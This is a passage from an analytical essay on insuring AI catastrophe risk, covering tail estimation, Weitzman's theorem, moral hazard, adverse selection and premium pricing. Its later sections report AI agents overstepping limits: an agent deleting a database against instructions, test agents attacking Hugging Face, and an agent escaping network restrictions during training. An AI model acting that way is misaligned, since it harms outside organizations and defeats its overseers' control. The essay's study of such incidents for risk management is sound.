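Estimating α and calculating the mean from it would help only a little. The standard error of the usual estimate is α divided by the square root of the number of losses, or 0.11 in this example. For an estimate of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. The average cost of a catastrophe is about $4 billion at the top of that range and infinite at the bottom. Over the same range, the expected payment on the Case A layer is between $1.6 billion and $2.6 billion, which is narrow enough for an underwriter to use.

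There are too few records of AI catastrophes to estimate the tail index α directly, so evidence has to come from other kinds of loss, such as cyber incidents. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an index of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in each data breach. If dollar losses had the same index and no upper limit, their mean would be infinite. However, the size of the population limits how many people a breach can expose, and costs need not rise in proportion to the number of people affected.

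Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in AI. They point out that the worst known incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026, and that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability.

The growing severity of the worst incidents is weak evidence that α has fallen, because a longer list of incidents will usually include a worse one. In a Pareto distribution, the largest of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). The team's index of incidents nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. With an unchanged tail, that increase alone would make the largest loss about four times as large if α were 1, and about 14 times if α were 0.5. The comparison of capability and reliability doesn't provide a value for α, but it is a better reason to expect thicker tails, since a business will trust a more capable agent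 with tasks in which a single failure costs more.

### When sharing losses makes them worse

Pooling reduced the house insurer's risk because the fires were independent and no fire could cost more than $200,000. If losses have a very fat tail, pooling can fail even when they are independent.

Suppose n insurers each hold one uncapped AI risk with the same tail index, and they agree to share all the losses equally. Each will then pay more than some large amount x if the total exceeds nx. In a fat-tailed distribution, a very large total nearly always comes from one enormous loss, so the chance is about n times the chance that a single loss exceeds nx:

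P(average > x) ≈ n × (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) × x^(−α)

Before the agreement, each insurer's chance of paying more than x was x^(−α), so sharing multiplies that chance by n^(1−α). With ten insurers and α = 2, each insurer is a tenth as likely to suffer a very large loss. With α = 1, sharing makes no difference. With α = 0.5, each insurer is about three times as likely to suffer a very large loss, because it now has a share in nine other risks, and even a tenth of a loss from any of them could be ruinous.

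Real losses have an upper limit, so pooling works if the pool is large enough. With α = 0.5 and a maximum of $100 trillion, about one catastrophe in 316 would reach the maximum, so a pool would probably need to include hundreds of catastrophes before the limit did much to steady the average. Sharing losses would harm a small group of insurers without giving them this benefit.

This can discourage insurers from starting a market that would work if enough of them joined. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, presents a formal model of this "nondiversification trap". Insurers may decline to offer catastrophe cover and stay out of the reinsurance market, even though the market as a whole has enough capacity to share the risk fully. The trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can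 lose no more than the capital they put in. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency to coordinate the insurers.

The twenty reinsurers who shared the Case A layer don't have this problem. The policy limit keeps the variance finite, so sharing independent losses reduces risk whatever the value of α.

### How Weitzman's theorem works

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts with future consumption, meaning what people will have left to consume after climate damage. He sets today's consumption at 1, writes future consumption as C, and works with its logarithm, Y = ln C. If Y follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, economists can calculate the value of protecting the future in the usual way.

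But nobody knows the standard deviation, so people have to infer it from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of scientific and economic studies. They must therefore average over all the values it might have, including a few very large ones. This turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle, but its tail falls off only as a power of the distance from the center. With ten degrees of freedom, a result at least five standard deviations below the center has a probability of about one in 3,700, compared with one in 3.5 million for the bell curve.

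The tail behaves like a power law with index n + k, where n is the number of observations and k measures the strength of prior knowledge. More data thins the tail, but it remains fat for any finite n.

The argument also uses marginal utility, the value to people of a little more consumption. A meal matters more to someone who is starving than to someone who has just eaten. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which marginal utility is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, marginal utility is four times today's level when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times today's level when consumption has fallen to 1%. Marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

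As a function of Y, marginal utility is e^(−ηY). As Y becomes more negative, marginal utility grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power. Their product eventually grows without limit, so expected marginal utility is infinite. With the original bell curve, the probability shrinks fast enough to keep expected marginal utility finite.

Expected marginal utility determines how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. If that utility is infinite, they would apparently give up almost anything. According to Pindyck, this implies that people would sacrifice close to 100% of GDP to limit warming, though he doubts that anyone would take that literally.

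Weitzman himself keeps the answer finite by adding a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization dies, and tying it to a number λ, which works like the value of a statistical life. For an individual, he suggests that λ is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. For civilization, it would presumably be much larger. The formal theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without bound as λ does.

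In one of Weitzman's examples, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, η is 2 and λ is 1,000. Society would then pay about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. His assumptions lead to a simple formula for this share:

share of consumption = pλ / (1 + pλ)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe. If λ were 100, the share would be 33%, and if it were 10,000, the share would be 98%. The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

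### Why infinite willingness to pay is not an infinite premium

The theorem concerns the value of consumption to the people who lose it, whereas an insurer pays in dollars. Suppose a disaster has already cut consumption to 1% of today's level and then cuts it to 0.1%. The second cut adds a dollar loss of only 0.9% of today's consumption. But if η is 2, it raises marginal utility from 10,000 times today's level to a million times. Society can never lose more than 100% of its consumption, so the expected dollar loss is finite even when expected marginal utility is infinite.

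Customers' enormous willingness to pay would also help an insurer, other things being equal, because they would accept a higher premium. Insurance against the collapse of civilization fails instead because the insurer's assets are claims on the economy that has collapsed, so it would have nothing of value to pay with.

A premium is impossible if the expected dollar loss is infinite, as it is for an uncapped Pareto loss with α of 1 or less. With α = 1.1, the expected loss is finite, but insurers could not estimate it accurately from any realistic loss record, so a premium would be unreliable. Neither problem depends on how people value consumption.

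Part of Weitzman's argument can still apply to an insurer. Pindyck separates the theorem into a step that fattens the tail and a step that multiplies it by unbounded marginal utility, and the first step alone might make an insurer's expected loss infinite. Suppose the insurer believes that the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, and it estimates the standard deviation from past claims. By Weitzman's reasoning, its forecast for the logarithm is a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The insurer has to take the exponential to convert the forecast back to dollars, and the exponential again grows faster than the tail shrinks. Its expected loss on an uncapped policy is therefore infinite, even with 1,000 claims on record.

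An insurer that modelled house fires this way, ignoring that a house can burn down only once, would also get an infinite expected loss. Fire insurers can sell policies because the value of the house and the policy limit cap the loss at a known amount. The calculation is therefore a good reason to avoid offering unlimited cover, but it isn't specific to AI.

### Objections to the theorem, and Weitzman's answers

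Economists disputed the theorem for years, mostly over whether it should guide climate policy. Several of their arguments would make an infinite answer finite by adding a bound, which is similar to an insurer setting a policy limit.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus doubted that the tail was fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. He studied falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, whose causes included wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices. For falls of more than about 15%, he estimated a Pareto index of 4.22. In his simplified version of the theorem, expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least one more than the index. With an index of 3, η would have to be 4 or more, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

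His most extreme cases are less reassuring. For falls of more than 70%, the estimated index was 2.36, with a wide margin of error, so an η of about 3.4 would be enough. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports from studies in macroeconomics and finance. These were also disasters in single countries, which could often trade with or get help from the rest of the world, so a worldwide disaster might have a different tail.

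Nordhaus also argues that the uncertain quantity may have a natural maximum. He uses 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to conclude that doubling carbon dioxide should warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. He cites a 2010 paper by Christopher Costello and colleagues as a rigorous proof that such a limit prevents the infinite result.

Weitzman anticipated this in his original article. Even if physics limits the temperature, he wrote, economists don't know how much damage would occur near the limit, so the loss of welfare remains practically unbounded. Truncating the distribution makes the loss finite, but it may still be very large and depend mostly on where the economist truncates.

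Pindyck accepts a fat tail for the sake of argument but objects to the assumption of infinite marginal utility. He notes that zero consumption usually means death and that people value avoiding death very highly but not infinitely. Nordhaus makes the same objection using the example of an asteroid. If marginal utility has no limit, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability that it will hit is 1 divided by a number with a million zeros.

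Pindyck shows the effect of capping marginal utility by comparing two forecasts of warming, one with a fat Pareto tail and the other with a thin exponential tail. Both give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. When η is 2 and marginal utility has no limit, expected marginal utility is infinite for the Pareto forecast and 13 for the exponential one, on a scale where its value today is 1. If marginal utility stops rising at 10°C of warming, when consumption has fallen by 91%, his formulas give about 12.8 for the Pareto forecast and 12.6 for the exponential one.

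However, the same formulas support Weitzman's reply. If marginal utility stops rising at 20°C instead, the figure for the Pareto forecast rises to 20.8, while the exponential forecast's reaches only 13.0. Where the bound is hardly matters with the thin tail, but it matters a great deal with the fat tail, and nobody knows where it should be. Pindyck's calculation shows that a fat tail need not dominate the answer, but it leaves open whether economists can know the answer.

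John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that the infinite quantity measures the value of the first guaranteed unit of consumption moved to the future. Once future people are certain to have that unit, their consumption can no longer fall to zero, and the value of further units is finite. An infinite value for the first unit does not imply that society should give up nearly all its income.

In a 2013 review of the debate, Antony Millner concluded that criticisms of the fat tail, and of the theorem's relevance to cost-benefit analysis, were valid for Weitzman's original model but could be answered by extending it. He found criticisms of the utility function more robust, but they raised an ethical question about how a society should value a catastrophe. Millner showed that some ways of combining people's preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely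 bad for each person.

Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. By then, he and Nordhaus were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that tail events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

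Weitzman made an exception that covers insurers, so they don't have to settle this dispute. He wrote that the problem goes away when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, or when the uncertainty affects only a small part of a portfolio. The Case A policy limit meets the first condition, and a reinsurer that takes a small share of the layer meets the second. The objection that a bound is arbitrary doesn't apply to a policy limit, because the parties chose it and a court can enforce it.

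### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Weitzman mentions AI only in passing. He lists "runaway computer systems" with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation among perhaps half a dozen possible disasters comparable to climate change, and says each may deserve its own analysis. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as an exotic example. Both papers suggest an application to AI without supporting it with a model or estimate.

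Weitzman shows what an analysis would involve by discussing asteroids and genetically modified crops. He considers the crops less worrying than climate change because natural selection has already tried countless mutations, which gives reason to doubt that artificial genes would take over in the wild. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike from orbits and past collisions. In his terms, knowledge is relatively strong in both cases, from theory or from data.

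This test gives different results for different AI risks. Losses from a failed model update can hardly exceed the business its users do with it plus the harm they cause to customers before someone switches it off. That maximum could be large, but we can identify what sets it. Loss of control over a highly capable system has no comparable record and no agreed mechanism that would cap the damage. It therefore seems closer to Weitzman's account of climate change, though this judgment is based on how little people know, not on a measurement of the tail. An engineered pandemic is somewhere in between, because epidemiologists know a good deal about natural diseases and the number of victims cannot exceed the population.

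### Losses that are bounded but look infinite

If no loss can exceed the world's wealth, an infinite expected dollar loss is an artifact of the model. But that limit doesn't make the average of past losses reliable enough for an insurer to use. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb developed a method for this situation and applied it to war deaths. These can't exceed the world's population, but the recorded death tolls look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean.

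Their method stretches the scale of losses so that the maximum moves out to infinity. If the smallest loss is $1 billion and the largest possible loss is H billion, each loss y becomes

z = 1 − H × ln((H − y) / (H − 1))

A loss far below the maximum hardly changes. If H is $100 trillion, a $10 billion loss stays almost exactly $10 billion, while a $50 trillion loss becomes about $69 trillion. The statistician fits an ordinary unbounded tail to the stretched losses, then converts back to the original scale and calculates the mean there. This mean is always finite. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb found that it was considerably larger than the average of the recorded deaths, because history does not include the worst wars that could have happened.

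For AI catastrophes with α = 0.5 and a maximum loss of $100 trillion, the same method gives an expected loss above the first $1 billion of about $560 billion. That is a little less than the $630 billion in the table, because the stretched scale makes losses near the maximum rarer. If the maximum is $10 trillion instead, the expected loss is about $175 billion. The method makes the expected loss finite, but the insurer still has to supply both the maximum and α, and a tenfold error in the maximum changes the expected loss about threefold. The method also needs enough recorded losses to fit a tail, which Cirillo and Taleb had from centuries of wars.

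### What remains of the argument for capped and uncapped cover

For Case C, the claim that no premium is possible is right in practice, if not literally. The expected loss is finite because the world's wealth is finite. But with a maximum loss of $100 trillion and a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the expected annual loss above the first $1 billion is about $10 million if α is 2 and $6.3 billion if α is 0.5. An insurer that picked a figure in between would be guessing, and sharing the risk with a few other insurers could make matters worse.

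In Case B, the sub-limit for shared failures acts as a cap. As long as the courts uphold it, the shape of the tail above the resulting $1 billion ceiling does not affect the premium for this part of the cover.

The claim also fails for Case A, where the expected payment after a catastrophe is between $0.9 billion and $4.3 billion for the three values of α. Even if every catastrophe used up the whole layer, the payment would be $9 billion. An insurer could calculate a premium on that assumption without estimating the tail, though the developer might refuse to pay it because it would be ten times the expected cost under α = 2.

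A cap helps less in a higher layer. Suppose a policy covers the part of a loss between $50 billion and $1 trillion. After a catastrophe, the expected payment is $19 million if α is 2, $3 billion if α is 1 and $49 billion if α is 0.5. The highest figure is about 2,600 times the lowest, compared with less than five times in Case A. With a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the expected loss could be from $190,000 to $490 million a year. The insurer knows it can lose at most $950 billion, but it has almost no basis for choosing a price.

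## Checking whether losses are accidental and policyholders stay careful

The premium calculations so far assume that insuring a developer does not change the chance of a loss. But the developer can change that chance by deciding how thoroughly to test a model, who may use it and when to switch it off. The textbook condition that losses be accidental and Berliner's criterion of information asymmetry both address this problem.

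### Accidental from the policyholder's standpoint

For insurance purposes, a loss is accidental if the policyholder neither wanted nor expected it, even if someone else caused it deliberately. A homeowner can therefore collect if a stranger burns down his house, but not if he burns it down himself. Standard American liability policies likewise exclude harm that the policyholder wanted or expected. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, notes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) that American law may also forbid coverage for punitive damages and for many intentional acts, especially crimes.

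Losses caused by an AI agent acting against instructions qualify as accidental fairly easily. Replit's agent deleted a database after the owner had told it to change nothing. Shavell explains that firms need insurance against their employees' negligence because no firm can control everything its employees do. Firms can't fully control AI agents either. Even if an agent carries out a harmful plan step by step, the company using it need not have intended the plan. But if a company left the same agent in charge of its database after three deletions, it would struggle to argue that a fourth was accidental.

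A criminal who misuses a model cannot insure against his own liability, but the developer can, because it did not want the crime. However, criminals choose their targets, and Trout points out that when one company improves its security, others can become more attractive to attack. Criminals might likewise switch to models with weaker safeguards, so one developer's risk could rise because its competitors had become more careful. Insurance can also attract crime, as when kidnappers demand more from people who have ransom cover. This is a bigger concern in Case B, where extortionists may target insured deployers, than in Case A, where a terrorist gains nothing from the developer's policy.

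The hardest case is a developer that knows about a hazard and releases the model anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could patch their systems. If someone had got around those restrictions and done $5 billion of damage, Anthropic would have known of the danger in advance. But knowing of a 1% chance of harm is different from expecting harm. Drivers know they might crash, and their insurers still pay. A court could reasonably find that a developer expected a loss if it released a model after its own testers had reported that it would leak customers' records in most deployments. In cases between these two, the parties would have to argue about how likely the harm was and what the developer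 knew.

If an insurer excluded every known hazard, developers would have a reason not to look for hazards, since a developer that skips a test has no bad result for the insurer to find. An insurer can avoid this by requiring the tests and covering any hazards the developer discloses before the policy starts.

### Who pays for a $50 million precaution

Moral hazard can arise even when nobody wants a loss. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $9 billion loss from 1% to 0.4%. The precaution saves an expected 0.6% × $9 billion = $54 million a year, slightly more than it costs, so a developer that has no insurance and enough money to pay the loss will buy it.

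If the developer has full insurance and the insurer cannot see whether it takes the precaution, the $54 million goes to the insurer, while the developer still pays the $50 million. It has no financial reason to take the precaution. The insurer might try co-insurance, in which the policyholder bears a fixed share of each loss. If s is that share, L the loss, c the cost of the precaution, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of loss without and with it, the developer buys the precaution only if

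s × (p₀ − p₁) × L > c

With 20% co-insurance, the left side is $10.8 million. To make the precaution worth $50 million to the developer, s would have to be above 93%, which would leave very little insurance. In Case A, having the developer bear the first $1 billion of each loss would add only $6 million a year to its incentive.

Co-insurance works better when precautions are cheap relative to what they save. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution reduces the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, an expected saving of $3,000. A policyholder will pay for it if he bears more than a third of the loss. A $60,000 policy leaves him with 40%, which is enough, and the fair premium is $4,200. Full cover would cost him $10,000, because the insurer would know he had no reason to take the precaution.

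The better remedy is a premium that depends on the precaution. Before expenses and the cost of capital, the insurer can charge the developer $90 million without the precaution and $36 million with it. The developer then gets the whole $54 million saving and buys the precaution. A central result of Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) is that full liability insurance need not make anyone less careful if insurers can observe care and base premiums on it. His basic model assumes that injurers can pay for all the harm they cause.

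### When insurance makes a developer more careful

A developer with only $5 billion of assets can lose no more than $5 billion, whatever it owes. The precaution reduces its expected loss by only 0.6% × $5 billion = $30 million, so the developer would skip it even without insurance. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot make it pay money it doesn't have. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the idea to an AI disaster that kills a million people, where the company pays nothing for damages beyond its assets and insurance.

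If this developer had to carry $9 billion of cover from an insurer that checked its precautions, spending $50 million on them would save it $54 million in premiums, so insurance would make it more careful.

| Developer | Yearly saving it gets from the precaution | Buys it for $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the loss, no insurance | $54 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, care unseen | Nothing | No |
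| 20% co-insurance, care unseen | $10.8 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium reflects care | $54 million | Yes |
| $5 billion of assets, no insurance | $30 million | No |
| $5 billion of assets, must buy full insurance, premium reflects care | $54 million | Yes |

The developer would be unlikely to buy the insurance voluntarily. Without insurance or the precaution, its expected loss is 1% × $5 billion, or $50 million a year. With both, it would pay $86 million: $36 million to the insurer and $50 million for the precaution. Trout therefore concludes that governments have to require the insurance if they want this effect.

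Requiring liability insurance can reduce care if insurers cannot monitor their policyholders. Suppose the precaution cost only $20 million. The developer with $5 billion of assets would buy it if uninsured, because the precaution would save $30 million, but not if the developer had full cover at a premium that did not depend on its care. Shavell argues that in such circumstances forbidding liability insurance may increase care.

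Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion liability, while smaller frontier developers probably could not, which would make them judgment-proof for a loss of that size. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown a great deal since then, but a high valuation is an uncertain source of compensation because a catastrophe could destroy it.

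Trout puts more weight on other reasons why developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each company pays for safety research that also helps its competitors. Suppose a $50 million research project would reduce the expected losses of five developers by $20 million each. None of them would pay for it alone. An insurer covering all five would save $100 million, so it would have good reason to fund the research.

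Insurance therefore makes policyholders more careful only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. In Trout's summary of the evidence from pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased harm, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced it. People in the industry also told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of insurers' attention. Both findings favor Case A, in which one policy puts $9 billion at risk.

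Anesthesiology is a more direct example of premiums that reward care. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims and used them to work out safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people regard the project as a major cause. A Case A insurer would not have the steady supply of claims that these insurers learned from.

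### The experience of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is closer to AI insurance, and its record is less encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers have done little to make their policyholders safer. Insurers usually assess a company with a long questionnaire, which may show that it uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. They base most premiums on the company's revenue or industry. A company that improves its security therefore often gets no discount, like the developer whose precaution the insurer can't see.

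Better inspections are available, but brokers and customers dislike them, and an insurer that insists on them may lose business to one that does not. Insurers also lack good evidence about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this partly to the lawyers insurers provide after an incident, who sometimes keep details out of the record in case those details help someone sue.

This last problem would exist even if insurers could observe everything. Suppose that for $5 million, lawyers could make the developer's mistakes harder to prove, reducing the chance that it has to pay for a catastrophe from 1% to 0.4%. The insurer's expected claims would fall by $54 million, as they would with the $50 million precaution, but catastrophes would be as frequent as before. The insurer would make more money by paying for the lawyers than for the precaution.

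Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made a broader case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites their examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles and co-payments among insurers' tools for preventing losses, because these are just the uninsured part of the loss. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior substantially. That may be true of cheap precautions, but a small deductible would not get a developer to take a $50 million precaution.

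Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) answers Schwarcz and Wolff. Cyber insurers now scan their policyholders' systems continuously, with help from the large cloud companies, and have agreed to require some controls of every policyholder, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout also argues that crude premiums do some good, because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more. Such premiums would discourage a developer from running more agents, but would give it no reason to make each agent safer.

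He concedes the point about lawyers and thinks only legislation can fix it. If a developer were liable for a catastrophe whether or not it had been careless, it would save much less by hiding evidence of carelessness. That would help in Case A, but the insurer would also have more claims to pay.

Moral hazard is probably not the main reason for cyber insurers' poor record. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company. The company bears the rest, so it still has a strong incentive to prevent breaches. Cyber insurers have mostly failed to add to that incentive.

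### What an underwriter could have known in 2026

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents under test took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July, which affected three organizations and happened during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

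An underwriter pricing a policy for either company in June could not have learned of these incidents from public sources. Asking the company might not have helped, because even an honest company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took a week to trace an attack by its own agents. The incidents also happened during testing, so an evaluation of the finished models might have missed the danger.

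The type of accident, however, was foreseeable. Trout's 2025 article describes a hypothetical model that escapes during pre-release testing and commits several major cybercrimes. An underwriter who took that example seriously could have asked whether agents under test had any route to outside systems, whether an independent team had tried to find one, and how quickly staff would notice an escape. The answers could have justified a higher premium or a requirement to fix the problem first, even though they would not have given her a probability.

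Such an incident was also no longer a surprise after July. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run. If a similar escape causes a large loss, an insurer may well argue that the developer knew enough to expect it.

The insurer would therefore like to have someone inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could see how a developer runs its tests and whether it keeps a precaution in place after getting the discount, which an outside evaluation of a model on a single day cannot establish.

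The pledges help an insurer only if the evaluators may share their findings with it. Insurers could make this permission a condition of cover. They would also want to know who chooses and pays the evaluators, since a developer can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Trout and colleagues recommend accreditation for outside auditors, which would make their reports easier to trust.

State law can supply some of the information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and it protects whistleblowers. A company's own report is weaker evidence than an independent audit, which a state could also require. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the act caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An insurer has a stronger sanction because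 it can refuse to pay a $9 billion claim if the developer lied about its safeguards.

Even a perfect audit can confirm only that the $50 million precaution is in place, and the insurer must also believe that it works. If the insurer estimates its effect at less than 93% of the true figure, the discount will be below $50 million and the developer will not buy the precaution. If a precaution with the same effect cost $5 million, the developer would buy it unless the insurer's estimate was below about a tenth of the true figure. Insurers are therefore more likely to succeed in promoting cheap safeguards than expensive ones whose value is uncertain.

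### Which companies would buy the cover

An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones also faces adverse selection. Suppose four developers each have a 0.4% chance a year of using up the Case A layer, and a fifth has a 3.4% chance. The average is 1%, so the insurer charges each of them $90 million. The four careful developers each have an expected loss of $36 million, so those that can afford to may insure themselves through a subsidiary instead. If all four leave, the insurer collects $90 million from the fifth and expects to pay it $306 million.

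With so few customers, the insurer can afford to inspect each one closely. A $2 million inspection adds about 2% to a $90 million premium. In Case B, a deployer with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim has an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and a $5,000 inspection would add 50% to that. The insurer needs cheaper methods, such as automated tests or usage data from the model provider. It may also overestimate how well policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed this risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

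Jia and colleagues expect information asymmetry to be serious, and they found some sign of adverse selection in their survey of 600 firms. Demand for cover was higher among firms that were more exposed to generative AI or had suffered worse failures with it. But firms with more to lose should want more insurance, and this harms the insurer only if it cannot identify them and charge them more. Past failures and heavy use of AI are among the easier things for an insurer to ask about.

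Selection can also work in the insurer's favor. Trout cites research in which people who bought more insurance against natural disasters also took more precautions, apparently because they worried more. Overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, so the most reckless developer may see no need for a policy. Monitoring can help insurers identify the safer developers among those that do want one. In an American study of car insurance, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once monitoring began.

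A law requiring every developer to buy cover would keep both the careful and the overconfident in the pool, but it would not help the insurer tell them apart. At a uniform $90 million, the four careful developers would each pay $54 million a year more than their expected losses, and the overconfident fifth would pay $216 million less than its own. The insurer would break even, but the developer that most needs to change would have the least reason to do so.

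## Calculating a premium and asking who could pay it

The insurer in Case A can lose at most $9 billion on one developer, and it needs a premium that makes this worth risking. The standard formula is

premium = expected loss + expenses + (required return × capital held)

Expenses include inspections, lawyers and the broker's commission. The last term is the capital charge. Investors can keep their capital in government bonds until it is needed to pay a claim, so they earn the safe rate of interest anyway. The required return in the formula is the return they want on top of that rate because a catastrophe could wipe out their money.

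### The price of the Case A layer

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of being liable for an AI catastrophe, and α is 1. The insurer then pays $2.3 billion on average after a catastrophe, so the expected loss is $23 million a year. If the insurer holds $9 billion for this policy alone and investors want 8% above the safe rate, the capital charge is $720 million a year. The annual premium is $743 million before expenses, and only 3% of it pays for expected claims.

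A large reinsurer would not need to hold that much, because the same capital can back its hurricane and earthquake policies. If diversification lets the reinsurer hold only a fifth of the $9 billion, the capital charge falls to $144 million and the premium to $167 million. Expenses equal to 10% of the premium would raise it to $186 million. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and it is too low if an AI catastrophe would also cause heavy losses on the reinsurer's investments.

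| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected loss | Premium with $9 billion of capital | Premium with $1.8 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.3 million | $722 million | $146 million |
| 1% | $23 million | $743 million | $167 million |
| 5% | $115 million | $835 million | $259 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the probability rises fiftyfold, but the premium rises by only 16% with the full $9 billion of capital and 77% with $1.8 billion. The expected loss exceeds the capital charge once the probability passes about 6% a year with $1.8 billion of capital, or 31% with $9 billion. Below those levels, misjudging the probability changes the premium less than misjudging the capital needed by the same percentage.

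This comparison treats the amount of capital as fixed, but many insurers set it by estimating what they would pay in a one-in-200 bad year. Applied to this layer alone, that rule requires no capital if the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, because a one-in-200 year would not include one. At 1% it requires $1 billion, since there is a 0.5% chance that the loss exceeds $2 billion. At 5% it requires the full $9 billion. The premiums at these three probabilities are $2.3 million, $103 million and $835 million. So the unknown probability matters less than the cost of capital only if the insurer holds capital against the policy limit, or a fixed share of it, instead of relying on its model to set the amount.

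Ambiguity also affects the return that investors require. Underwriters in the earlier experiments charged more when experts disagreed about a probability, and investors may do the same. If investors require a 12% return instead of 8% on $1.8 billion of capital, the premium rises from $167 million to $239 million. An increase in the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to about 4% would raise the premium by the same amount.

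### Why capital is hard to keep ready

The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell argued in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risks* (1997) that capital is the real obstacle to insuring catastrophes. An insurer collects premiums steadily, but catastrophe claims are rare and very large. Saving $23 million a year towards a $9 billion claim would take about 390 years, so the insurer needs nearly all the money on the first day.

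Financial markets have plenty of money. Jaffee and Russell give institutional reasons why insurers hold so little of it. American accounting rules did not let an insurer earmark funds for a disaster that had not happened yet, and the tax authorities treated money it set aside as profit. Holding a lot of liquid assets also made a company a tempting takeover target.

On this view, better estimates of AI risk would not be enough to create a market for Case A. That seems right for an insurer that holds capital against its full limit, but less convincing for one that uses the one-in-200 rule, because a reliable estimate of 1% instead of 5% would free $8 billion of capital.

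### Checking the 8% against catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds provide a check on the 8%, because investors put up the whole sum at risk and the issuer must pay them enough to take that risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a specified AI catastrophe happened, the entity would use the money to pay for the damage.

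The proposed coupon is the expected loss plus a multiple of it:

coupon = expected loss × (1 + multiple)

AI Frontiers puts past multiples at roughly 2 to 5, using data from Artemis, which tracks the market, with higher multiples for new or poorly modelled risks. At those multiples, a bond that loses 2% of its value in an average year would pay investors 4–10% above the expected loss, so 8% is within the normal range. For AI, the proposal assumes the same 2% expected loss and a multiple of 4 to 6, which makes the coupon 10–14%, or 8–12% above the expected loss.

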